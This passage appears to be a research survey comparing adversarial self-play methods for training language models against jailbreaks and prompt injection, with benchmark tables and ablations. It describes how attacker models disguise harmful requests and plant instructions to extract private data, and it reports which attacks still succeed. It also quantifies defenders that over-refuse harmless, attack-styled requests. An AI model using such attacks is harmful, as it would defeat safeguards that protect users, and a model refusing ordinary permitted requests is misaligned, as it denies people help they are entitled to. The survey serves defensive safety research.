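Since equilibrium in the harm-only game doesn't ensure usefulness, La Malfa and colleagues propose a different objective. Let Π₀ be the set of defenders that never allow harm, whatever the attacker does. Among these, they look for the one that is most useful to the benign user it serves worst:

max over π in Π₀, min over benign purposes: E[ helpfulness ]

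A defender that refuses everything is still allowed, but its helpfulness is 0, so any defender that has zero failures and gives every kind of benign user some help scores higher. Helpfulness can no longer compensate for harm, as it could when a single reward covered both. The limit of zero failures applies to every attack, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm.

The defender with an exact watchman solves this problem under two further conditions. First, helpfulness must add up turn by turn, so that a worse answer now can't make a much better one possible later. Second, if a benign conversation can reach a state that the watchman marks as risky, some attacker must be able to reach it too and cause harm if the defender answers. Every zero-failure defender then has to refuse in those states. In safe states, the defender with the watchman gives the most helpful answer available, so no other member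 of Π₀ can do better at any turn.

The objective also has a weakness, because it considers only the benign user who fares worst. If no zero-failure defender can serve even one particular benign purpose, every such defender scores 0, and one that refuses everything does as well as the rest. Averaging over benign users would avoid this tie, but developers would have to decide how common each purpose is.

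A monitor that makes mistakes also cannot guarantee zero failures. La Malfa and colleagues bound the effect of these mistakes using the chance of missing a dangerous turn (the miss rate) and the chance of a false alarm on a turn where a benign user needs an answer (the false-alarm rate). Over N turns, the probability of harm is at most N times the miss rate. With 20 turns and a miss rate of 0.5%, it is at most 10%. If helpfulness adds up across turns, a false-alarm rate of 5% preserves at least 95% of the exact watchman's helpfulness, however long the conversation. Longer conversations therefore need a lower miss rate to keep the same bound on harm, which may be worth some extra false alarms.

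Each of these rates is the monitor's error rate on the conversation where it does worst, not an average over typical conversations, because an attacker would choose the worst case. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, missing a single dangerous conversation makes its miss rate 100%, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

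## Does training the attacker help more than using fixed attacks?

An attacker-defender game adds three things to standard training. The defender practises on disguised requests, a model writes those requests, and that model keeps learning as the defender improves. Only the last makes the training a game, so to measure what the game contributes, we need to compare two training runs that differ only in whether the attacker learns.

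A learning attacker should help if the training algorithm, like MAGIC's, compares a group of answers to each prompt and learns nothing when they all get the same reward. With eight answers per group, about 99% of groups contain both safe and unsafe answers if the attack works half the time, but only about 8% do if it works 1% of the time. A fixed attacker's success rate falls as the defender improves, so its prompts become less useful for training, while a learning attacker may be able to push the rate back up.

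### Self-play against defender-only training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compares Self-RedTeam with a version in which the model plays only the defender. The table gives attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with and without the supervised training on ordinary conversation.

| Model | Before training | Defender only | Self-play | Defender only, with supervised data | Self-play, with supervised data |
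|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6% | 68.1% | 51.0% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% | 59.4% | 31.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| The same Llama without safeguards | 99.1% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play did better than defender-only training in all ten comparisons, and it nearly halved the attack success rate for the largest Qwen model without supervised data. The paper describes defender-only training as using static attacks, but its 26,000 prompts were plainly worded WildJailbreak requests, not rewrites by a frozen attacker. Self-play used the same kind of prompts and had the attacker rewrite half of them. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of seeing any disguised prompts with the benefit of an attacker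 that learns. To separate them, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third version in which the starting model, with no further training, rewrote half the prompts throughout.

The defender-only model soon gave harmless answers to almost everything it saw in training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to static attacks, but plain requests are also easier to recognise. Self-play also had 50% more training samples. The extra samples are probably the attacker's own prompts, since it rewrites half the seeds. If so, the defender had no more practice at answering in self-play than in defender-only training.

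On other benchmarks, the advantage mostly disappears once both versions use supervised data. On DAN, attack success against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% without it. The smaller Qwen models and the ordinary Llama model also did very slightly worse with self-play, and only the Llama model without safeguards improved. On disguised HarmBench prompts, self-play helped three models and slightly hurt two. Self-play's clearest gains are on WildJailbreak, whose disguised prompts are rewritten from the kind of request that Self-RedTeam uses as seeds.

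Some of those gains also come from greater caution. In all ten comparisons, the self-play model answered fewer of WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts than the defender-only model, by 0.5 to 10 percentage points.

### AdvGame with a fixed attacker

AdvGame's experiments come much closer to isolating the effect of training the attacker against the defender. Paulus and colleagues trained one version with an attacker that learned only to write in the required format and got no reward for beating the defender. This attacker still wrote new prompts for every seed instead of drawing them from a fixed list. Another version trained the attacker to beat the defender but generated training text with the current models instead of their averaged copies. All the versions started from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

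| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Helpfulness score, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Training against the fixed attacker achieved 99% of AdvGame's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the attacker learning. But training the attacker as well removed about half of the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and a third on DAN, though hardly any on HarmBench. General helpfulness stayed about the same.

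Removing the averaged copies did far more damage than keeping the attacker fixed. On WildJailbreak, it raised attack success by 41 points, compared with 8 for the fixed attacker. On HarmBench, the increases were 15 points and less than half a point. Using a judge that scores answers separately instead of comparing them also did more damage than keeping the attacker fixed. Without averaging, AdvGame did worse on HarmBench and WildJailbreak than Self-RedTeam did in the same team's tests, even though AdvGame still had a separate attacker that learned.

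Averaging may be what makes the game work, so we can't yet conclude that averaging matters and the game doesn't. Paulus and colleagues suggest that models overfit to recent changes without averaging, and a defender probably encounters more of these changes when the attacker is learning too. Their ablations change one component at a time, so they don't include a fixed attacker without averaging. If that version also did badly, averaging would be a general improvement to this kind of training, but if it did well, averaging would mainly be a remedy for a problem the game creates.

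AdvGame's way of judging answers may also help explain why the fixed attacker was so effective. The judge picks the better of two answers even when both are safe, so the defender can still learn from an easy attack. With a method that only labels answers safe or unsafe, the defender would learn nothing from the same prompt, so training might depend more on an attacker that improves along with the defender.

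This comparison uses benchmarks made of fixed lists of prompts, but the argument for worst-case training is that real attackers adapt. Paulus and colleagues tested the full version of AdvGame against adaptive attacks, but not the version with the fixed attacker. Training against a learning attacker could therefore help more than these figures show.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI made a similar comparison at a larger scale, which it described in *GPT-Red* in July 2026. GPT-Red is an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a message, web page or file to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. It learns alongside a collection of defenders. A training step runs as follows:

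1. The training program chooses a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to reveal private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft. It can do this several times before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. An invalid attack earns nothing.
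4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. The program updates both models.

The rewards are often not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the planted instructions but fails at its task, neither player succeeds.

To test whether the attacker's learning matters, OpenAI trained small GPT-5-series defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that learned through self-play. The researchers measured how well the defenders resisted unfamiliar direct prompt injections, in which the attack arrives in a chat message. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up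 the most robust. The paper plots the results but doesn't give the size of the gap in its text.

The frozen attacker that can revise its attacks is a useful control because it can keep changing a prompt until it works, but starts each attempt with the same level of skill. It trained a weaker defender than the learning attacker did, which suggests that repeated search isn't a full substitute for learning. These results may not carry over to harmful requests, where Self-RedTeam and AdvGame have to rely on a model's judgement of whether an attack worked. In the direct prompt-injection tasks, a program can often check this, for instance by looking for a secret number in the answer.

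OpenAI also checked whether the attacker and defender were cycling through the same strategies, as in the earlier example with attack styles A and B. It saved versions of both models during training and tested them against one another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, including old versions. An attacker that had only been switching between styles would probably have lost some of its ability to beat the old defenders.

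Training also made the attacker stronger. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from, on ten tasks that required stealing data from a coding agent. Both had the same tools, and each attempted the set three separate times. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

The full GPT-Red training run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls it the largest safety training run ever documented. The results show that this kind of training can work at the scale of a leading model, but not how much of the success comes from the method and how much from the computing power.

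OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, along with many ordinary tasks. It had used GPT-Red's predecessors in the same way since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red itself learned by attacking other models. This procedure doesn't require GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 to keep adapting until neither can gain by changing its strategy, so the equilibrium theorems don't apply to GPT-5.6.

For one set of attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often and kept the stronger half for testing. An opponent trying to win would have used the stronger half in training. GPT-5.6's scores on attacks held out from training are therefore evidence that a strong attacker can write good training data. Across several releases, the process resembles the older routine of attacking a model and then patching it, but with a much better attacker.

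### Strength at the start, or continued learning?

A trained attacker could help because it is strong, whether or not it keeps learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), a Microsoft study, provides some evidence on this. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1. It then trains with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender, with training switching between them every ten steps.

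Both models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same input, as MAGIC's training does. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge, rewarding the attacker for obtaining harmful, detailed answers and for writing coherent prompts that keep to the original goal. The defender is rewarded for avoiding such answers to harmful requests and for answering benign ones helpfully. The algorithm normalises each kind of reward separately before combining them, so that a reward that varies little still influences training.

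Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of this recipe one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. The table shows average attack success rates and their standard deviations.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Rewards combined before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Players take turns every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
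| Attacker starts without prior training | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

Starting with an untrained attacker gave the worst average on all three benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so the defender soon dominates and most of its answers get the same reward. The evidence is suggestive, but three runs with such varied results are too few to establish a ten-point difference on WildJailbreak.

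A larger attacker also seemed to help. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, in one run of each. But the defender's compliance with disguised benign prompts also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. A stronger attacker doesn't always produce a stronger defender, though, as the adapter experiments of La Malfa and colleagues showed.

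None of these versions freezes the attacker once the defender starts training, so they show the value of a strong start but not of continued learning. Similar variation between runs would also weaken AdvGame's evidence. If its WildJailbreak scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.6, only slightly less than the 8-point benefit from training the attacker. AdvGame uses a different training algorithm and may be more stable, but its comparison needs repeating with several seeds.

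Another study from June 2026, *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues), emphasises the variety of the attacks. It trains an attacker without showing it any examples of attacks. The attacker's reward is a score for how specific and convincing the harmful answer is, multiplied by a score for how well that answer fulfils the original request. An attack that succeeds by changing the subject therefore gets almost no reward.

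Markasserithodi and colleagues collected the successful attacks and used them to train a defender based on Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewritings raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewritings from 0% to 48%. Progress was limited because, when they sampled several answers to the same prompt, the defender usually refused in all of them or complied in all of them. They then had it generate many answers to each rewriting, selected the best refusals, and used supervised training to make it refuse this way more consistently. They included ordinary helpful answers to keep it from refusing harmless requests.

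This defender reduced the average severity of harmful answers by 43.2% across five attack methods absent from its training. An otherwise identical defender trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not generalise this way. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the narrow range of attacks in ordinary safety training is an important reason for its failures.

The comparison in CHASE supports using a broad set of attacks, but the attacker may not need to respond to the defender's progress. CHASE can alternate between training the two models, but the reported results come from a single cycle. The attacker finishes learning before the defender begins, so the defender trains on a fixed collection of attacks. A second cycle, in which the same attacker trained against the improved defender and supplied a new collection, could show how much further adaptation adds.

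### Why attackers repeat themselves

Training an attacker doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Perez and colleagues found that theirs settled on asking about invisibility. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, which trained through self-play, with one that trained against a frozen defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in each attacker's training into 35 known strategies. A single strategy accounted for 86.3% of the attacks against the frozen defender, while no strategy accounted for more than 29.8% in self-play.

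The effective number of strategies, which equals n when an attacker uses n strategies equally often, was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the attacker with a frozen opponent. By a measure based on similarity of meaning, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse.

Much of this difference seems to come from the other attacker becoming repetitive, since self-play increased diversity of meaning by only about 4% over the model before training. Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play discovered new attacks, because these were much less predictable to the starting model than its own attacks. This is weaker evidence, because almost any substantial training makes a model's text less predictable to the version it started from.

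OpenAI had the same problem even when the defender was learning. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When there were more defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, the attacker probed each one for its particular weaknesses.

A simple example has two defenders and three attacks. Attack 1 works 60% of the time on the first defender and never on the second. Attack 2 has these rates reversed, and attack 3 works 40% of the time on both. An attacker that meets only the first defender should always use attack 1. If it meets both equally often but can't tell them apart, attacks 1 and 2 each succeed 30% of the time, so it should always use attack 3. If it can test its opponent first, it should use attack 1 on the first defender and attack 2 on the second, succeeding 60% of the time. In this example, a mixed population encourages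 variety only because the attacker can find out which defender it faces, as GPT-Red can by trying out its drafts.

OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for one defender on the other eight. Many were too specific to transfer well. All nine defenders were frozen, so differences between defenders can produce tailored attacks even when the defenders aren't learning.

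Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to preserve variety by changing the training algorithm. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and had each write eight attacks for every test goal. The first was trained normally, the second received a bonus for less predictable word choices, and the third used a method that adjusts the size of updates to keep this unpredictability stable.

| Training method | Attack success | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Diversity of meaning (higher is more varied) |
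|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for unpredictable wording | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Adjusted updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but less successful, and a larger bonus made the text incoherent. Adjusting the updates changed little. The researchers read the attacks and found that both methods mostly reworded the same few approaches. A model's next word can be very hard to predict even when its attacks almost always use the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a varied group of defenders as OpenAI does.

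They think this lack of variety may explain why their defender remained weak on DAN, where 24.0% of attacks succeeded in their main run, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame. A low attack success rate can also hide the effects of training against a narrow attacker. In Self-RedTeam, the version without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. For the Llama model without safeguards, this version reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 6.2%, compared with 53.6% for self-play with reasoning, but it answered only 47.0% of disguised benign prompts, compared with 91.8%. The defender may have learned to refuse anything that resembled the few attacks it had seen, although being unable to reason before answering may also have contributed.

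## Do the trained models withstand unfamiliar attacks, and do they stay helpful?

A defender that "generalises" may resist new prompts of the kind it trained on, fixed attacks that other people collected, or attacks that adapt to its answers. It may also stay safe in settings missing from its training, such as long conversations or tasks that involve tools. Good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good results on the others.

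### New prompts of a familiar kind

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all take training seeds from WildJailbreak, so that dataset's disguised harmful prompts are new to the trained models but not very different from their training data. All three methods do well on these prompts. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, AdvGame lowered attack success from 58.6% to 6.4% in tests by Paulus and colleagues, and MAGIC lowered it from 65.9% to 14.7% in tests by Wen and colleagues.

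OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 on direct attacks by GPT-Red, the attacker that helped train it, belong in the same group. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one especially difficult category of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.1, which was trained for robustness but not against a strong automated attacker, resisted 5.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, according to an August 2026 update to OpenAI's safety documentation, a version called GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

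Much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. And because GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and most of the test attacks, the results are better evidence that GPT-5.6 can withstand GPT-Red's style of attack than that it can withstand other attackers' styles.

### Fixed attacks from other sources

DAN, the collection of jailbreak prompts from real users, is a harder test for some of these models. After AdvGame training, the Llama model still failed on 42.0% of DAN attacks, down from 49.3%. That is a 15% reduction, compared with 89% on WildJailbreak. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the same method reduced successful attacks by 88% on WildJailbreak and 72% on DAN.

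MAGIC's Llama model did much better on DAN, where attack success fell from 51.7% to 5.0% in Wen and colleagues' tests. This may be because MAGIC's attacker starts by imitating 20 rewriting strategies, including role-play, which is also common in DAN. Attacks from another source may still resemble those used in training.

Markasserithodi and colleagues found that the defender from CHASE, which trained on a fixed collection of varied attacks, was similarly uneven. On the JailbreakBench benchmark, it resisted every stored attack from two automated methods, PAIR and GCG, but failed on 27.8% of a set of hand-written role-play prompts.

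OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 contest. The model resisted all of them. The grader had marked one attack as successful, but researchers inspected it and found that this was a mistake. However, the test replayed old attacks, so the contestants couldn't see how GPT-5.6 responded and try something else.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

The CHASE results show how much an attacker's chance to adapt can matter. The defender never failed on stored PAIR attacks. When the researchers ran PAIR against the defender, letting it revise its prompts after each refusal, training reduced the average severity of harmful answers by only 20% to 28%. The two tests use different measures, but the second result is clearly less impressive. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks got past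 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Paulus and colleagues tested each of their models against three adaptive attack methods and AdvGame's own trained attacker. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
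| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame withstands PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, far better than Self-RedTeam does. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam are about equal against GCG, which often produces unreadable text and needs access to the model's internals, and roughly a quarter of its attacks still succeed. Paulus and colleagues deliberately focus on readable attacks and suggest that separate filters could catch improbable text. This division of labour is reasonable, but AdvGame's defender is therefore not meant to be the only protection.

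Models trained on readable attacks aren't always most vulnerable to GCG, though. Wen and colleagues tested the Qwen model against their own implementation of several attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge. They included Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison.

| Attack | Original Qwen | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 37.5% |
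| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | Not tested |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 35.0% |

MAGIC had the lowest attack success rate against every method except AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack, which succeeded on more than half of the requests. This result bears on Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. They also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved at first, but further progress became increasingly difficult.

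An attacker that has stopped improving is not necessarily playing its best response. If AutoDAN-Turbo can still break the defender on most requests, better attacks exist than the ones MAGIC's attacker had learned. This suggests that training settled at a point where this particular attacker could no longer improve. It doesn't give an exact distance from equilibrium, because the requests and the judge differ from those in training, and none of these studies measures that distance over all prompts.

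*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tests its method, Self-RedTeam, against adaptive attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5. For the seven-billion-parameter model, training cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. PAIR's rate roughly halved for the three-billion and 14-billion models, but AutoDAN's fell only from 51.8% to 45.2% for the three-billion one. AutoDAN's success rate against the original 14-billion model was 17.0%, about half its rate against the trained seven-billion model, so the choice of starting model can matter more than self-play training.

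OpenAI gave GPT-Red fresh access to GPT-5.6 and let it refine its attacks in the scenarios from the 2025 contest. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, continuing a steady decline since GPT-5.3. The August update that TechRepublic describes gives similar averages for indirect attacks, which arrive through material such as emails, web pages and files: 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

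Whether 3.77% is low depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts were independent, 18 of them would give a roughly even chance of at least one success. But the successes may be concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios, and repeated attempts would then help less in the others. TechRepublic cautions that the percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI's contest exercise left out the protections that surround the model in its products, and those protections probably make real attacks harder.

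OpenAI describes some of those protections in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and planned to keep running automated attacks after release. Since GPT-5.6's adaptive results also come mostly from GPT-Red, testing with a different attacker of similar strength would better show how broadly the model resists attacks.

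### Conversations, tools and other new settings

Self-RedTeam trains on one prompt and one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues tested whether its defenders could also withstand X-Teaming, a system of language models that plans attacks over several turns and adapts them. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the three-billion Qwen model, from 88% to 80% for the seven-billion one and from 76% to 66% for the largest, so most attacks still succeeded against all three.

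Wen and colleagues' results for MAGIC are similar. They made ten attempts per harmful request and reported both how often at least one attempt worked and how often each attacking prompt worked. All the models are versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Training | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | Share of attacking prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 50.7% |
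| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |

The first measure is demanding. If the ten attempts were independent, cutting each one's chance of success from 50% to 25% would lower the chance of at least one success only from 99.9% to 94.4%. By the second measure, MAGIC reduced successful attacks by about 15%, while Self-RedTeam hardly reduced them. Wen and colleagues call MAGIC's improvement substantial, but a user who tried ten approaches would still usually succeed with at least one.

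Training on conversations may work better. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues train the attacker and defender over several turns and report that the defender became more robust, including to harmful goals absent from training. Their largest model has 35 billion parameters, but only about three billion are active for each word. Most of the other academic results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and it isn't clear that they would hold for much larger ones.

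GPT-5.6 provides the main evidence on tools. OpenAI excluded one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, from the training on attacks. It also excluded all agentic coding tasks, in which the model works with files and software tools, and the stronger half of some sets of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6's success rate rose above 50% on all of these held-out sets and reached 89% on the best.

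OpenAI picked many of the held-out attacks because they had already worked on a model, so they are much harder than average. This helps explain why these scores are worse than the perfect result on human attacks and the failure rate below 4% in the contest scenarios. OpenAI also notes that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The gain on agentic coding is encouraging because GPT-5.6 had not trained on attacks in that domain.

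Prompt injection is only one kind of attack, and OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, unfold over several turns or seek harmful content. GPT-5.6's prompt injection scores therefore don't establish how well this approach works for the harmful requests that Self-RedTeam and AdvGame address.

Safety training can even make a model's answers to harmful requests in other languages worse. After CHASE training, the average severity of answers to harmful JailbreakBench requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic rose from 0.040 to 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1. Markasserithodi and colleagues note that the answers still contained little usable information, and they attribute the rise to a slight weakening of the model's safety in other languages.

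### Why scores from different papers don't match

Four of the teams tested the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before giving it their own safety training, so their results should be the same.

| Measure | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 85.9% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 18.8% |
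| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 30.3% | 38.6% | 36.5% | 23.7% |
| Benign requests answered, XSTest | 94.8% | 82.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% |

The results differ partly because the teams used different judges. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. The teams may also have selected different prompts from HarmBench and WildGuardTest, which contain both plain and disguised requests.

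Liu and colleagues report the highest attack success rate on WildJailbreak but a lower rate than Paulus and colleagues on HarmBench. Because no judge or team is consistently stricter, no simple correction would put all the scores on one scale.

The XSTest scores that Bullwinkel and colleagues report can't support their conclusion that their defenders comply more often than AdvGame's. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Linux process. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's score of 81.2% from Paulus and colleagues and placed it beside their own measurements. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, the original model scored 82.4%, so AdvGame lost about one point. The loss appears to be 14 points in the new table because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the original model at 95.6%.

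Comparing the change each team measured with its own judge is safer, though the results still differ. Three teams ran PAIR against the seven-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model. Its developers found that training removed 39% of the successful attacks, Wen and colleagues found 28%, and Paulus and colleagues found 17%. Each team had some incentive to favor its own method, since the two outside teams were promoting rivals to Self-RedTeam. Still, all three found an improvement, which makes Self-RedTeam one of the better-tested methods here.

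### More refusals

Attack success rate doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model can easily score well by refusing nearly every request. Liu and colleagues tested a different safety method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from the Llama model. But the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's benign requests, down from 92.4%.

The game methods do much better than that, partly because they also train on benign prompts. The table shows how often models answered benign requests before and after training, with each team measuring its own method. The results for Bullwinkel and colleagues' method are for the defender trained against the larger attacker.

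| Method and model | Disguised benign requests, WildJailbreak | Plain benign requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGame, Llama 3.1 | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
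| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 | 99.2% → 96.8% | 90.8% → 93.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Compliance on XSTest changed little and often improved. It fell on WildJailbreak's benign requests, which have the elaborate wording of an attack. The extreme case is AdvGame's Llama model, which answered more of the alarming but plainly worded questions than before, yet refused nearly a third of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests because of their style as well as their intent.

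The practical trade-off depends on how many elaborately worded prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000 of them, of which 50 are harmful, and the benchmark rates apply. AdvGame's Llama model would give about 26 fewer harmful answers than the original and refuse about 275 more harmless requests, or roughly ten extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The Qwen model would give about 31 fewer harmful answers and refuse 53 more harmless requests. Ten extra refusals might be justified to prevent serious harm, but not to prevent a mildly offensive joke.

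MAGIC's ablations suggest that a learning attacker may be useful mainly for keeping this cost down. They again use the seven-billion Qwen model.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised benign requests answered | XSTest requests answered | Conversation score, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain harmful prompts | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
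| Trained attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Attacks succeed most often against the defender trained with full MAGIC, compared with the other two training methods. But the defender trained without an attacker refused half of the disguised benign requests, and the one trained with a frozen attacker became less helpful on all three measures. Wen and colleagues argue that the full method gives the best balance. That seems right for most uses, although the versions may differ mainly in how cautious they are. A cleaner test would be to adjust the rewards until two versions refused equally often, then compare their attack success rates.

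### Worse conversation

A model that answers every benign request can still give poor answers. On AlpacaEval 2, Self-RedTeam without supervised data lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. When training also included ordinary conversation, the win rate was 38.1%.

The drop is more likely to come from the requirement to reason in a set format, which was new to the original model, than from the game itself. Training only the defender lowered the score almost as much, to 22.5%, while self-play without private reasoning left it at 37.7%, even with no supervised data. MAGIC reports a similar effect. When its defender was required to reason, the score fell from 33.2% to 30.8% and compliance on XSTest fell from 94.5% to 70.0%.

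But private reasoning can also help. Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 93.6% of disguised benign requests when it reasoned privately, and only 52.8% when it didn't. Reasoning may help a model tell a suspicious style from a harmful purpose, if the model also learns to use reasoning in ordinary conversation.

Even with supervised data, the Llama model's AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version with Self-RedTeam's public code and measured a much larger fall, from 29.9% to 13.1%. They may have left out the optional supervised data or used settings that suited the model less well.

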